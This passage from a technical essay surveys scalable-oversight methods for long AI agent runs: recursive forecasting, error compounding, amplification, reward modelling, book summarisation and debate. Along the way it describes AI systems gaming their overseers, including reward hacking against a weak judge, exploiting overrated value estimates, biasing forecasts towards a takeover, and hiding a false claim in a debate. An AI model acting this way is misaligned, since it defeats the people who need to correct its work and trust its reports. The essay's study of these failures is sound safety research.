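The same reasoning applies to August, and to a chain of any length.

However, each forecast is only as good as the one it predicts. If the model can predict in September that its October forecast will be too optimistic, its best September forecast will include that optimism. Arun argues that if the model can foresee a mistake in September, it should be able to avoid it in October, when doing so would improve its score. This assumes that the model will be at least as good at spotting the mistake later. It also requires the last forecast to be scored against the real result. Otherwise the model could answer 0.5 every time and predict its own forecasts perfectly, without giving the developers any information about the outcome.

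### What the argument needs

The final measurement has to be sound. If someone tampers with it, the chain passes the false result back to every earlier forecast. Arun also considers that a model asked to forecast an AI takeover might give whatever answer the victorious AIs would favour, because they would then control the scoring and hand out the rewards. Arun suggests forecasting events whose outcomes should be known well before any takeover, such as the first failures of the measures meant to keep AIs under control.

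The forecast also must not change the outcome it predicts. Suppose several AI companies ask the same model whether their competitors will stick to cautious release schedules. The model predicts that they won't, each company speeds up to avoid falling behind, and the forecast comes true. Developers could ask the model what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, but this gets harder when the model acts in the world between forecasts, as a maintenance agent constantly does.

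The model has to expect that developers will really score it this way. If it treats the question as a test that will never affect its training, it has no incentive tied to its next forecast. Developers therefore need a record of doing what they tell their models they will do. They may not need to score every question, since Arun expects occasional scoring to work almost as well.

The last condition is that developers don't train another policy to maximise the forecast. Training on progressively longer recordings breaks this condition by design. Recording the new policy on complete jobs helps, because any errors in $V_k$ that the policy exploited show up as a gap between the predicted and actual scores. But if the overseer's scores are also wrong, those errors may not produce a gap.

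There is evidence that training a policy on changes in a forecast can work when the forecast is tied to a known answer. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained language-model agents to answer difficult questions by searching documents. After each search or page view, a frozen copy of the original model calculated its probability of giving the correct answer based on what the agent had found so far. The agent earned credit when that probability rose and lost credit when it fell, in addition to the usual reward for a correct final answer. Halving the remaining gap, measured in log-probability, earned $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ points. A search often only lists links, and the useful page comes a step or two later, so each action also received some credit for the progress that followed it.

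On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard search questions, a model with 4 billion parameters improved from 7.2 to 35.6 and one with 30 billion improved from 8.4 to 42.6. The lower scores are from untrained agents, so part of the gain must come from the ordinary reward for correct answers. Tao and colleagues also had the correct answers from the start, but nobody has a correct answer for how a billing database should look after a year.

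Developers may not need a chain where old results exist. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model to forecast past events using only information from before each one. A separate, fixed model then looks up the result. Developers with an archive of old maintenance jobs could likewise show a model the first ten hours of a job and score its forecast against how the job ended. This seems better than a chain whenever the archive covers the question, because no intermediate forecast can introduce an error. A chain is still useful for predicting how a newly trained agent's work will hold up in a year, since no archive contains that result.

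### Errors that enter once and errors that enter at every link

Arun reports no experiments on recursive forecasting. How well it works depends largely on how errors carry through the chain. Some errors enter only once. If gaps in the model's knowledge of elections make its October forecast 0.1 too high, the earlier forecasts will also be 0.1 too high, but a longer chain doesn't increase the error.

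Other errors enter at every link. Suppose the model likes to give high forecasts and chooses $p$ to maximise its expected score plus a small bonus $bp$. Let $q$ now stand for the forecast it expects to make next. With squared error, it maximises $-(p-q)^2 + bp$, which gives

$$p = q + \frac{b}{2}.$$

If $b = 0.1$, every link adds 0.05, and six links turn an honest 0.10 into 0.40. This is Arun's linear case.

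The exponential case uses the logarithmic score, which rewards a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The model then maximises $q\ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p) + bp$, which gives

$$p = q + b\,p(1-p).$$

For a small $p$, each link multiplies the forecast by about $1/(1-b)$, or 1.11 in this example.

Exponential growth under the logarithmic score is slower here than the growth under squared error. Six links raise a forecast of 0.10 to only 0.17. Since $p(1-p)$ is never more than one quarter, each link adds at most 0.025, half as much as with squared error. The logarithmic score also works better if the model is biased towards low forecasts. For example, if the company has a 1% chance of losing all its customer data and $b = -0.1$, the forecast falls to zero at the first link under squared error, but is still about 0.6% after six links under the logarithmic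 score. If the bias is equally strong under both scores, the logarithmic score is the better choice for rare disasters.

Training can correct these biases because they leave a visible gap between one forecast and the next. If unbiased revisions are typically about 0.1 in either direction, their average over 100 questions is uncertain by about 0.01, so a consistent bias of 0.05 is easy to detect. An error that enters only once leaves no gap until the real result is known.

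However, early forecasts can be inaccurate even when the gaps between neighbouring forecasts are small. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this with simulated combination locks of 256 to 4,096 positions. At each position, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared TD learning that looked one step ahead with a version that looked 64 steps ahead. The two methods had similar TD errors, but the one-step estimates were much further from the true values, and their error grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

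If every hourly estimate is half a point too high compared with the next, a developer checking neighbouring hours will see only half a point of error, but the estimate for the start of a 64-hour job will be 32 points too high. With eight-hour links and the same error per link, it will be only 4 points too high. If the errors are instead randomly high or low, most of them cancel out, and over 64 hourly links they typically add up to about 4 points.

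Longer links therefore help even if each one is no more accurate. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) shows that errors can accumulate by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma^h)$ for links of $h$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per hour, this factor is nearly eight times smaller for eight-hour links than for one-hour links. Park and colleagues tested longer links on four simulated robot tasks, using up to a billion recorded steps. They found large improvements, but none of their methods mastered all four tasks.

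For the maintenance job, developers can avoid hourly links by fitting $V_k$ to the total scores of complete recordings. But errors can still pass from one round to the next, because earlier agents help judge the new recordings.

### How errors grow from round to round

Suppose each round enlarges the error it inherits by 20%. Over the six doublings from one hour to 64, the original error grows by a factor of

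$$1.2^6 \approx 2.99.$$

If each round enlarges the inherited error by 20%, an error of 5 points grows to almost 15 after six rounds. If every round also adds a new error of 1 point, which later rounds enlarge too, the total reaches about 25. But if each round shrinks the inherited error by 20% and still adds 1 point, the total stays at 5 however many rounds follow. Making the inherited error shrink each round therefore helps more than starting with a slightly smaller error.

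The 20% is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured the figure for this kind of training. Developers could measure it by raising some of the inherited scores by 5 points and checking how far the next round's scores move. They should also keep the number of rounds small. If each round adds only an hour, 63 rounds are needed, and 20% growth per round would multiply the original error by almost 100,000 if the scoring scale allowed it. Each of the six doublings would have to enlarge errors nearly sevenfold to produce the same total error.

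Training also tends to make overestimates worse. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) describes how a policy learns to choose actions that the value estimate overrates. The next estimate then overrates the states that lead to those actions, and the error spreads. When every round used the same recordings, one round of improvement often did better than several. New recordings make the error less likely to spread because they show what the overrated actions lead to. A developer who reused the first round's recordings to save money would lose that protection.

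An experiment with language-model agents gives some reason for caution about value estimates in general. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) compared two ways of handling training runs that reached a cut-off before finishing. Treating everything after the cut-off as worth zero led to faster learning and more successes than using the learned value estimate. With a randomly initialised estimate and no warm-up, training collapsed immediately.

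Setting later rewards to zero would not work for the maintenance agent, because the agent would again ignore whatever happens after each segment. But the result supports fitting $V_k$ carefully before the policy trains on it, and perhaps lowering its predictions where the recordings are sparse.

### Old recordings and a new policy

Old recordings can lack the situations that a new policy reaches, as with the agent that never wrote tests. The mismatch gets worse as segments get longer, even if the old agent tried every action that the new one takes. Suppose a segment contains ten decisions, and the old agent had a 50% chance of making the same choice as the new agent at each one. On average, only one recording in 1,024 would match the new agent throughout, so a set of 1,000 recordings may well contain no match.

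In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer measured this drift in software-engineering agents. A student model learned to imitate a stronger expert model from recordings of its runs. Lauffer converted the history of each run, up to a given turn, into a list of numbers representing its content, and compared the student's runs with the expert's. The student's runs moved further from the expert's as they went on, while different groups of expert runs stayed close together. Student models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters drifted by similar amounts. A student can drift without making mistakes, just by approaching a bug differently.

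A better algorithm cannot always make up for recordings of the wrong policy. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, errors multiply at every step when someone evaluates one policy from the recordings of another, even if a linear formula could express the true values exactly. *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (2021) identifies conditions under which errors do not multiply. One is that the estimator can exactly represent the result of every update it may have to make. Developers can't easily check this condition for a language model, so making new recordings from saved states is safer.

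### How mistakes compound in imitation

The cost of the mismatch is best understood in *imitation learning*, where a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. Developers might train the first maintenance agent this way, from recordings of engineers. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that if the agent disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states the expert visits, its extra cost over $T$ steps is at most

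$$T^2\varepsilon,$$

when a single step can cost at most 1. Up to $T\varepsilon$ of its runs contain a mistake, and a mistake can take the agent into unfamiliar states where everything afterwards goes wrong.

Suppose an agent writes one file an hour and copies the date format of the file before it. There are two possible formats. When the previous file is correct, it picks the wrong one 0.1% of the time. On its own, after one slip it keeps copying the wrong format until a second slip happens to undo the first. The expected number of wrong files is

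$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2},$$

which is 2.0 for a 64-hour job and 7.6 for a 128-hour one. Doubling the length almost quadruples the number of mistakes. If each slip affected only its own file, the averages would be 0.06 and 0.13.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, reduced the growth with an algorithm called DAgger. The agent does the task itself, the expert labels each state it reached with the right action, and the agent retrains on all the labels collected so far. This repeats until the agent has learned what to do in the situations its own mistakes create. If it still disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states that it visits itself, its extra cost is at most

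$$uT\varepsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

For a 64-hour job with one decision an hour and an error rate of 0.1%, the limit without corrections is 4.1. With corrections, it is 0.32 if an expert can repair any mistake at a cost of at most $u = 5$. The gap is far larger if we count the job's 7,680 individual actions. At an error rate of 0.01% per action, the limit without corrections is about 5,900, which guarantees very little when the worst possible cost is 7,680. With corrections and the same $u$, it is 3.8. But if the agent deletes the only copy of the customer records, no expert can repair the damage. Then $u$ can be as large as $T$, which removes the advantage of corrections.

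Labelling every action would be expensive for a language-model agent, and it would produce isolated corrections instead of complete runs, leaving no finished software to test. Lauffer instead had the student start each job and the expert take over partway through and finish it. The student then trained only on the expert's part, and only if the finished software passed its tests. This worked better than copying complete expert runs, and training on both kinds of recordings worked best. With the mixed runs added to its training, a 32-billion-parameter model fixed several percentage points more of the bugs in a standard benchmark.

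Training the student on its own successful runs often made it worse. Some of these runs passed every test but contained bad habits, such as repeatedly reading the same files, and training reinforced those habits. A developer who kept every recording with a good final score would probably have the same problem.

### When the quadratic penalty disappears

The $T^2\varepsilon$ limit assumes that the error rate per action stays the same as jobs get longer. But a longer recording also contains more actions to learn from. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, NeurIPS 2024) showed that these extra actions can completely cancel out the penalty for length.

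Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same state. Until the agent first disagrees with the expert, both of them pass through the same states. The chance that a run contains a disagreement is therefore the same whether the agent or the expert is in control. If the total score of a run lies between 0 and $R$, the agent loses at most $R$ times that chance. Training on the logarithmic loss, which is how developers normally train language models, makes the chance of a disagreement anywhere in the run fall in proportion to the number of recordings, however long the runs are. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the loss is at most

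$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2N/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of recordings and $N$ is the number of policies the agent could have learned. With a million possible policies, 1,000 recordings and $\delta = 0.05$, the agent's success rate is within 14 percentage points of the expert's. The length of the job does not appear in the formula.

The result requires that the agent could learn the expert's policy and doesn't have to learn each step separately. The table shows how the guaranteed limit on the loss grows with the job's length, $T$.

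| | Same parameters at every step | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total score limited to a fixed range | no growth | proportional to $T$ |
| Score of up to 1 at every step | proportional to $T$ | proportional to $T^2$ |

Language models use the same parameters throughout, so the favourable column applies to them. For the cases in that column, Foster and colleagues prove that live corrections from the expert bring no general advantage. They also trained agents to walk in a simulator for 50 to 500 steps and to play an Atari game for 50 to 300. The agents came as close to their experts on long tasks as on short ones, and sometimes slightly closer. Results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut.

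An expert that acts differently on different occasions, such as a language model that samples its actions at random, is harder to copy. When every step is scored, the number of recordings needed for a given total loss can again grow with $T^2$, unless each action has little effect on the rest of the job.

The penalty can also return if the agent cannot represent the expert's policy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, showed that ordinary next-token training can then produce a model whose error exceeds the best available model's by a factor proportional to $T$. Every method that adds up a separate loss for each step has the same worst case, including methods that use live corrections. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, found an efficient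 algorithm that reduces the factor to about $\sqrt{T}$ for a simple class of models. They also proved that, assuming NP problems have no efficient randomised solution, no efficient algorithm can do better in general if it must return a single model from that class. For 7,680 actions, the factor falls from 7,680 to about 88, ignoring constants.

This probably explains why corrections helped Lauffer's students even though in theory they didn't have to. A small model may be unable to reproduce everything a stronger one does. Recordings of human engineers have a similar problem. If an engineer leaves one database table alone because a colleague warned her about it over lunch, no agent, however large, could learn that policy from the recording. Asking engineers to write down what they know before they start would take a few minutes per job and would remove some of these cases.

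## How can earlier agents help people judge longer runs?

An earlier agent can help a person judge a longer run by answering questions about the recording (iterated amplification), checking parts of the work (recursive reward modelling), or arguing with another agent about whether the work was good (debate). All three approaches date from 2018, and in each a person makes the final judgment, at least at first.

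A useful test for all of them is the recording in which the agent drops the time zone from payment dates in hour 3 and patches the resulting billing error in hour 50. The person judging the run has not read the recording, and the notes do not connect the patch to the dropped time zone.

### Iterated amplification

In iterated amplification, a person judges with help from several copies of the current agent. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, the copies answer those, and the person combines the answers. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call the person and copies together $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, where $H$ is the person and $X$ is the agent.

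Suppose a person needs to judge whether the database change in hour 3 was good work. They might ask one copy what the change did to each field, and it answers that the payment dates lost their time zone. A second copy, asked which later actions touched the same fields, answers that only the repair in hour 50 touched those dates again. A third, asked what that repair fixed, answers that it corrected charges made on the wrong day. The person can see from these short answers that the agent caused the wrong charges, without reading 64 hours of recording.

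Training then teaches the agent to give the combined answer directly. Once an agent that could judge one hour has learned to judge two hours without help, two copies of it can help a person judge four hours, and so on up to 64. The agent has learned to do the lower levels in one step, so nobody has to repeat all 63 joins for every new recording. To save the person's time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and that model produces most of the training examples.

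The method works only if a person with several copies does better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the agent can still learn from them. The training questions must also include every kind of subquestion the person will ask, or the copies will have to answer kinds of questions they never trained on.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small puzzles with known answers. The agent had to follow an item through up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle, evaluate a chain of variable assignments, add up a function over all inputs matching a pattern, find the shortest path through a network, and find which tree a point belongs to. A hand-written program played the part of $H$. To find where an item lands after 40 shuffles, for example, it would ask where the item lands after 20, then where an item in that position lands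 after another 20.

The agent learned the puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program per puzzle, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the agent used about twice as much computation per question.

Errors could have built up from level to level, because an answer to the shuffling puzzle is right only if both halves are right. If the agent were right 98% of the time and copied every mistake in the combined answers, it would be right 96% of the time at the next level and 27% of the time after six levels. Accuracy did not fall this way, probably because the correct rule was easier to learn than scattered mistakes. A human judge's mistakes may be more consistent, and if the judge always overlooks time zones, the agent will learn to overlook them too.

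These are old results from small models. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results also don't show whether people can split up real tasks, because the program already had a method for splitting the puzzles built in.

### From three months of work to six

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, has sketched a version of amplification with much longer steps. Developers would first build an AI that faithfully simulates a top expert doing three months of work. Many copies of it would together build and check a simulation of the same expert doing six months of work. Copies of that simulation would then build one for twelve months, and so on. After twelve doublings, the simulated work would span about a thousand years.

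The advantage is that each simulation has to judge something only slightly more capable than itself. Clymer bets that ten copies with three months each could tell whether another simulation was as competent as the expert would be after six months. The people at the start cannot control the later simulations, so they have to trust each one to build its successor honestly.

One critic replied that many copies working for three months cannot in general do what one expert does in six. In some calculations, each step depends on the last, so extra workers barely speed them up. The copies could instead work one after another, but then the first must fit everything it has learned into what it hands to the second. It may leave things out, just as an engineer who has spent three months with a billing system would not think to write down many of the things she knows.

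This objection is weaker when the copies only judge existing work. The recording of a 64-hour job is complete, so many copies can examine different parts at once, and any of them can check the original if a summary leaves something out. Some steps in judging still depend on earlier ones, since a copy must suspect the database change before looking for its effects, but judging usually has fewer such steps than doing the work.

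The critic also argued that dividing the work into tiny steps would solve the handover problem but create another, because steps that are safe individually can be unsafe together. Suppose the maintenance agent starts writing customers' email addresses to an internal log in hour 10. The reviewer of that hour approves, because only employees can read the log. In hour 30 the agent opens the log to an outside contractor. The reviewer of that hour also approves, believing that the log contains only technical messages. Together, the two changes expose the customers' addresses to the contractor.

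The same critic said that the research organisation Ought had tried dividing work in roughly this way and that the approach had not worked at all. Clymer conceded that his scheme was probably far from the best. He had meant it to show how a series of handovers could preserve safety if no simulation was badly misaligned to begin with. He expects developers to train more capable agents mostly on tasks with known answers, with a little human oversight at the end, and those agents to find better methods later. To deal with errors that build up, he suggested using varied simulations that would fail in different ways and could notice each other's failures.

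Eliezer Yudkowsky, the expert Clymer used as his example, doubted that the first step would succeed. He thought an AI able to simulate him would already be dangerous. Clymer agreed that this might well be true by default, and said that preventing it was the main problem left for people to solve. The proposal therefore depends on a trustworthy first agent but does not explain how to get one. Such an agent is easier to get for the maintenance job, because it only has to do an hour of work that a person can check in full.

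### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes recursive reward modelling, in which the previous agent, $A_{k-1}$, helps a person score the outcome of a new agent's task. $A_{k-1}$ can summarise material, check details, examine the new agent's internal workings or solve small problems that the person hands over. A *reward model* learns to predict the person's scores, and the new agent, $A_k$, trains by reinforcement learning to earn high scores from that model.

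A helper does a different task from the agent it helps to judge. If the new agent writes a fantasy novel, a helper can summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how a character develops, all of which are easier than writing the novel. For the 64-hour recording, helpers could rerun the tests, list every change to customer data, and compare a sample of charges from before and after hour 3. The comparison would reveal the wrong dates, so the person would give the run a lower score, and the reward model would learn to do the same for similar runs.

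The procedure relies on judging being easier than doing, which is often true of maintenance. One engineer may spend six hours finding the cause of a crash, while another may need only five minutes to confirm that it no longer happens. But confirming that a change broke nothing is much harder. Proving that the billing system has no faults could mean checking every charge, even though one wrong charge is enough to prove that it has a fault.

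The evaluation also has to cover everything that matters. If no helper checks security, the new agent can neglect it whenever that raises its score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests having one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for what the list leaves out. The paper doesn't settle whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next.

### OpenAI's book summaries

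In 2021, OpenAI tried a combination of these ideas on whole novels. This is the closest early test on long material, although its GPT-3-family models could process only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, at a time.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, split each book into about 200 passages. A model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. At each level, people wrote example summaries or chose the better of two that the model had written. Above the lowest level, they worked from the model's summaries from the level below. A person took more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, in total over 50 times as long as one of these smaller tasks.

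For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which the model had never seen, and rated its summaries on a seven-point scale. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but the average was well below that of summaries written by people. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir left out that he became president.

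Mistakes accumulated from one level of summaries to the next. Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single level, probably in part because of how people judged them. People compared each summary only with the summaries below it, so they couldn't catch mistakes already in those summaries. They also agreed with each other less when the summaries below were less coherent, which made the training signal worse near the top.

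Training on every level of summary was no better than training on only the first dozen or so passages of each book and the summary that joined them. The last model trained on every level was worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not fully explain why. But more training on single passages generally led to better summaries at the next level, which is a good reason to make sure that agents can judge one-hour recordings reliably before asking them to judge two-hour ones.

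Wu and colleagues also trained each summary as a separate task, so the model was not rewarded for keeping a small detail that a later summary would need. Mystery novels depend on such details, and so does judging a run in which payment dates lost their time zone 47 hours before anything went wrong. Rewarding the lower summaries for how well they support the final judgment might help, though it would bring back the problem of credit assignment.

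Giving the summariser a question was more promising. In a small sample of 100 questions about books and films, ordinary summaries contained enough to answer 10 correctly. When the model knew the question while writing the summaries at every level, they contained enough to answer 29. An overseer who already suspected the payment dates could use this method to trace them through the recording. But the model has to summarise the whole text again for each question.

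A summary of a novel is also easier to trust than a summary of an agent's recording, because the novelist was not trying to get a good score from the person reading the summary.

### Learning by imitation or by reinforcement

A person with a team of helpers is slow, so developers train a single agent to do what the team does. This is called *distillation*, and there are two common ways to do it. In imitation, the team answers a question $q$ and the agent learns to give the same answer. In reinforcement learning, the agent gives an answer and the team scores it. The two objectives are

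$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{team}}\big[\ln \pi(a \mid q)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[R_{\text{team}}(q, a)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $a$ is an answer and $R_{\text{team}}$ is the team's score. The important difference is where the answers come from. In imitation they come from the team. In reinforcement learning they come from the agent, so training can find answers that the team would never have given but scores highly, whether or not they are good.

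Wei Dai had this danger in mind when he warned about training for a long time against any judge, and it made him worry more about reinforcement learning than about imitation. It can arise without the agent trying to fool anyone, so an overseer who searched the agent's reasoning for a plan to deceive might find nothing.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) have since measured how quickly a judge can fail. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model on mathematics problems using scores from a weaker model that did not change during training, and kept the correct answers aside to check the results. The trained model's scores kept rising, but its accuracy improved at first and then fell. A developer who saw only the scores would have thought that training was going well.

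Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, was more sceptical than Christiano about giving up imitation. He wanted the agent to learn its answers by imitation while the amplified overseer separately inspected the agent's internal workings. He also expected dangerous changes to appear gradually during training. The overseer could then search the saved versions of the agent for the last one it could vouch for, and retrain from there. A search that halves the range each time would take about ten inspections for 1,000 saved versions. Wei Dai was much more optimistic about this arrangement, but he doubted that future training methods would always change an agent gradually.

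Christiano wants reinforcement learning because safe agents have to compete with others. Suppose updating the database tables in a certain order prevents failures, for reasons nobody can easily work out. Reinforcement learning can discover the order by trial and error, but an agent that only imitates its overseer will not use that order until the overseer discovers it. Christiano also thinks imitation leaves part of the problem unsolved, because an agent that matches the team's answers in training may still behave differently in a new situation.

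Reinforcement learning had a practical advantage for the book summaries because people could compare two summaries in less than a third of the time they needed to write one. A model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons also clearly outperformed one trained by imitation on 20,000 written summaries. But reinforcement learning produced odd habits. At one point the model started favouring summaries that began by saying some character "reflects". Wu and colleagues therefore started each new round of reinforcement learning from a model trained by imitation.

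Developers could do something similar for the maintenance job by training the judging agent by imitation and only the maintenance agent by reinforcement learning. The judging agent would have no incentive to find answers that merely please its overseer. The maintenance agent could still find flaws in the judging agent, so the overseer would have to keep checking a sample of the judging agent's scores. Cost limits how large that sample can be. If the full team costs ten times as much to run as the maintenance agent, having the team score a tenth of that agent's actions doubles the total cost.

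### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two agents debate by taking turns making short statements, and then a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss, and both train by playing against copies of themselves. An earlier policy that has already worked on similar jobs could start out as the critic in the loop.

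Suppose one agent defends the database change in hour 3. The critic replies that the change moved some payments to the wrong day. The defender says the fault in hour 50 had another cause. The critic points to one customer who paid at 11:40 pm on 3 May and whose new record gives the date as 4 May. The judge only has to look up that record. Unlike someone joining summaries, the critic has a reason to look for the connection, because finding it wins the debate.

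Debate works if it is easier to expose a false claim than to defend one, and if the argument ends at a point the judge can check. In theory, it lets a person judge much harder problems than they could directly. Irving and colleagues compare direct judging to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Debate between perfect players would let the same judge settle any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which includes working out who wins many board games. In a small experiment, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debating agents chose which pixels it saw.

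Experiments with people have had less impressive results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development. About half of them started with the wrong general belief about it. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, the share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not much better than tossing a coin. Talking to a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements made no significant difference. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

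Results were mixed when models judged the debates. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could have been chance. In panels of identical models, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one. The opposite was true in panels of different models, so a developer who wants several earlier agents to judge a recording together should probably not use copies of the same one.

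These debates were at most 600 words long, but long recordings may suit debate better than short questions do. Carro and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. A judge who has no time to read a 64-hour recording is in a similar position.

Kenton and colleagues also tested debate in training by adding a critic that argued against each solution. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy no longer collapsed after its peak. That peak rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to the 77.3% the model reached when trained on the correct answers. The model learned sooner to exploit an even weaker judge, but letting the agent that proposed the solution reply to the critic made up for this.

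The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting criticisms to at most 150 words. That may be enough to explain a mistake in a mathematics problem, but explaining a fault that involves the database, the billing system and a repair 47 hours later could need more.

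### Faults that nobody can find

Debate can fail even if both agents know that a claim is false. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest agent divides a false claim into many smaller ones so that nobody can find the false one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers. Suppose a dishonest agent claims that the product of two huge primes is itself prime. The agent divides the possible factors into ranges and, for each range, claims that it contains no factor. A quick test shows the critic that the number is not prime, but finding a factor could take longer than the age of the universe, so the critic cannot say which of the smaller claims is false.

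Something similar could happen in the software job. Suppose the agent rewrites 200 parts of the billing system and claims that each works as before. The month's total charges come out slightly too low, but neither agent can tell which part caused the error. If the critic picks a part at random, it will almost certainly pick one that works. If a debate has three steps with ten claims at each, random picks would reach the fault in only one debate in 1,000.

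Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the critic does not have to find it. An agent called Alice makes the claims and another called Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a claim and bets that Bob's estimate is too low or too high. They divide that claim further and repeat the process until they reach a question that a person can answer. If Bob's estimate is $p$ and the answer is $z$ (1 for true, 0 for false), Alice wins

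$$z - p$$

for betting that the estimate was too low, and $p - z$ for betting that it was too high. Bob loses whatever she wins.

Suppose exactly one of ten claims is false and nobody knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and adds that they cannot all be true. If Alice picks a claim and bets that 90% is too low, she has a 90% chance of winning 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Hiding the false claim no longer helps, because Bob can correctly say that the claims are not all true without knowing which one is false.

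Bob might instead cast doubt on good work. Suppose he says the work has only a 50% chance of being sound. Either his estimates for the smaller claims together imply a higher chance, which Alice can bet on immediately, or at least one of them is clearly too low, and she can challenge it step by step until they reach a question that a person answers. The stakes rise at each step so that Alice gains more by catching Bob late than she lost along the way.

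This works only if the argument does not depend too delicately on its parts. Suppose the software is sound only if all of 100 claims are true. Bob can give each one a 0.5% chance of being the false one, which makes the whole as likely to be unsound as sound. Each of his estimates is then almost right, so Alice wins very little by correcting one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be *stable*. If each smaller claim changes from true to false, or the reverse, with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most

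$$\rho\,\varepsilon,$$

and the smaller $\rho$ is, the better. If two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives $\rho = 4$. An argument that needs all 100 of its claims has $\rho = 100$.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with $d$ levels. If Alice is honest, knows the answers to all the smaller claims and can divide the question in a stable way, she can expect to win at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on almost every question, whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, there is a Bob who needs not much more computation than she does and who limits her average winnings to

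$$\frac{c}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $c$ is the share of questions she answers correctly and $\eta$ is an error that Bob can make smaller by computing more. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. The second result holds even if her argument is unstable, so an unstable argument may cause the judge to reject good work but should not help bad work on average.

The July 2026 version of the paper corrects a mistake in the original definition of stability. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) has since studied the condition further.

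The theorem proves that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure used in the proof needs the true answers, so developers could not use it to build him and would have to rely on training. The limit on Bob's computation also contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of claims at each step. This factor is 64 for two claims but more than a billion for ten, so each step can contain only a few claims.

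In the maintenance job, a claim that the billing system charges nearly all customers correctly could rest on thousands of overlapping checks, which would make it fairly stable. A claim that nobody can break the encryption would not be stable, because a single bad line of code could make it false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for less exact ones. Such proofs could cover some claims about encryption.

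### Tests on long work

The newest experiments on long recordings mostly test models as judges. They show how much a person could rely on an earlier agent's interpretation of a recording, but not how well the person and the agent would judge it together.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can find the decisions in software work that a user ought to check. In one part, a program's code differs from its documentation in five places but still passes all its existing tests, much like the billing system after hour 3. Another part uses 100 real sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The judging model sees only what happened before the objection and has to identify the decision that prompted it.

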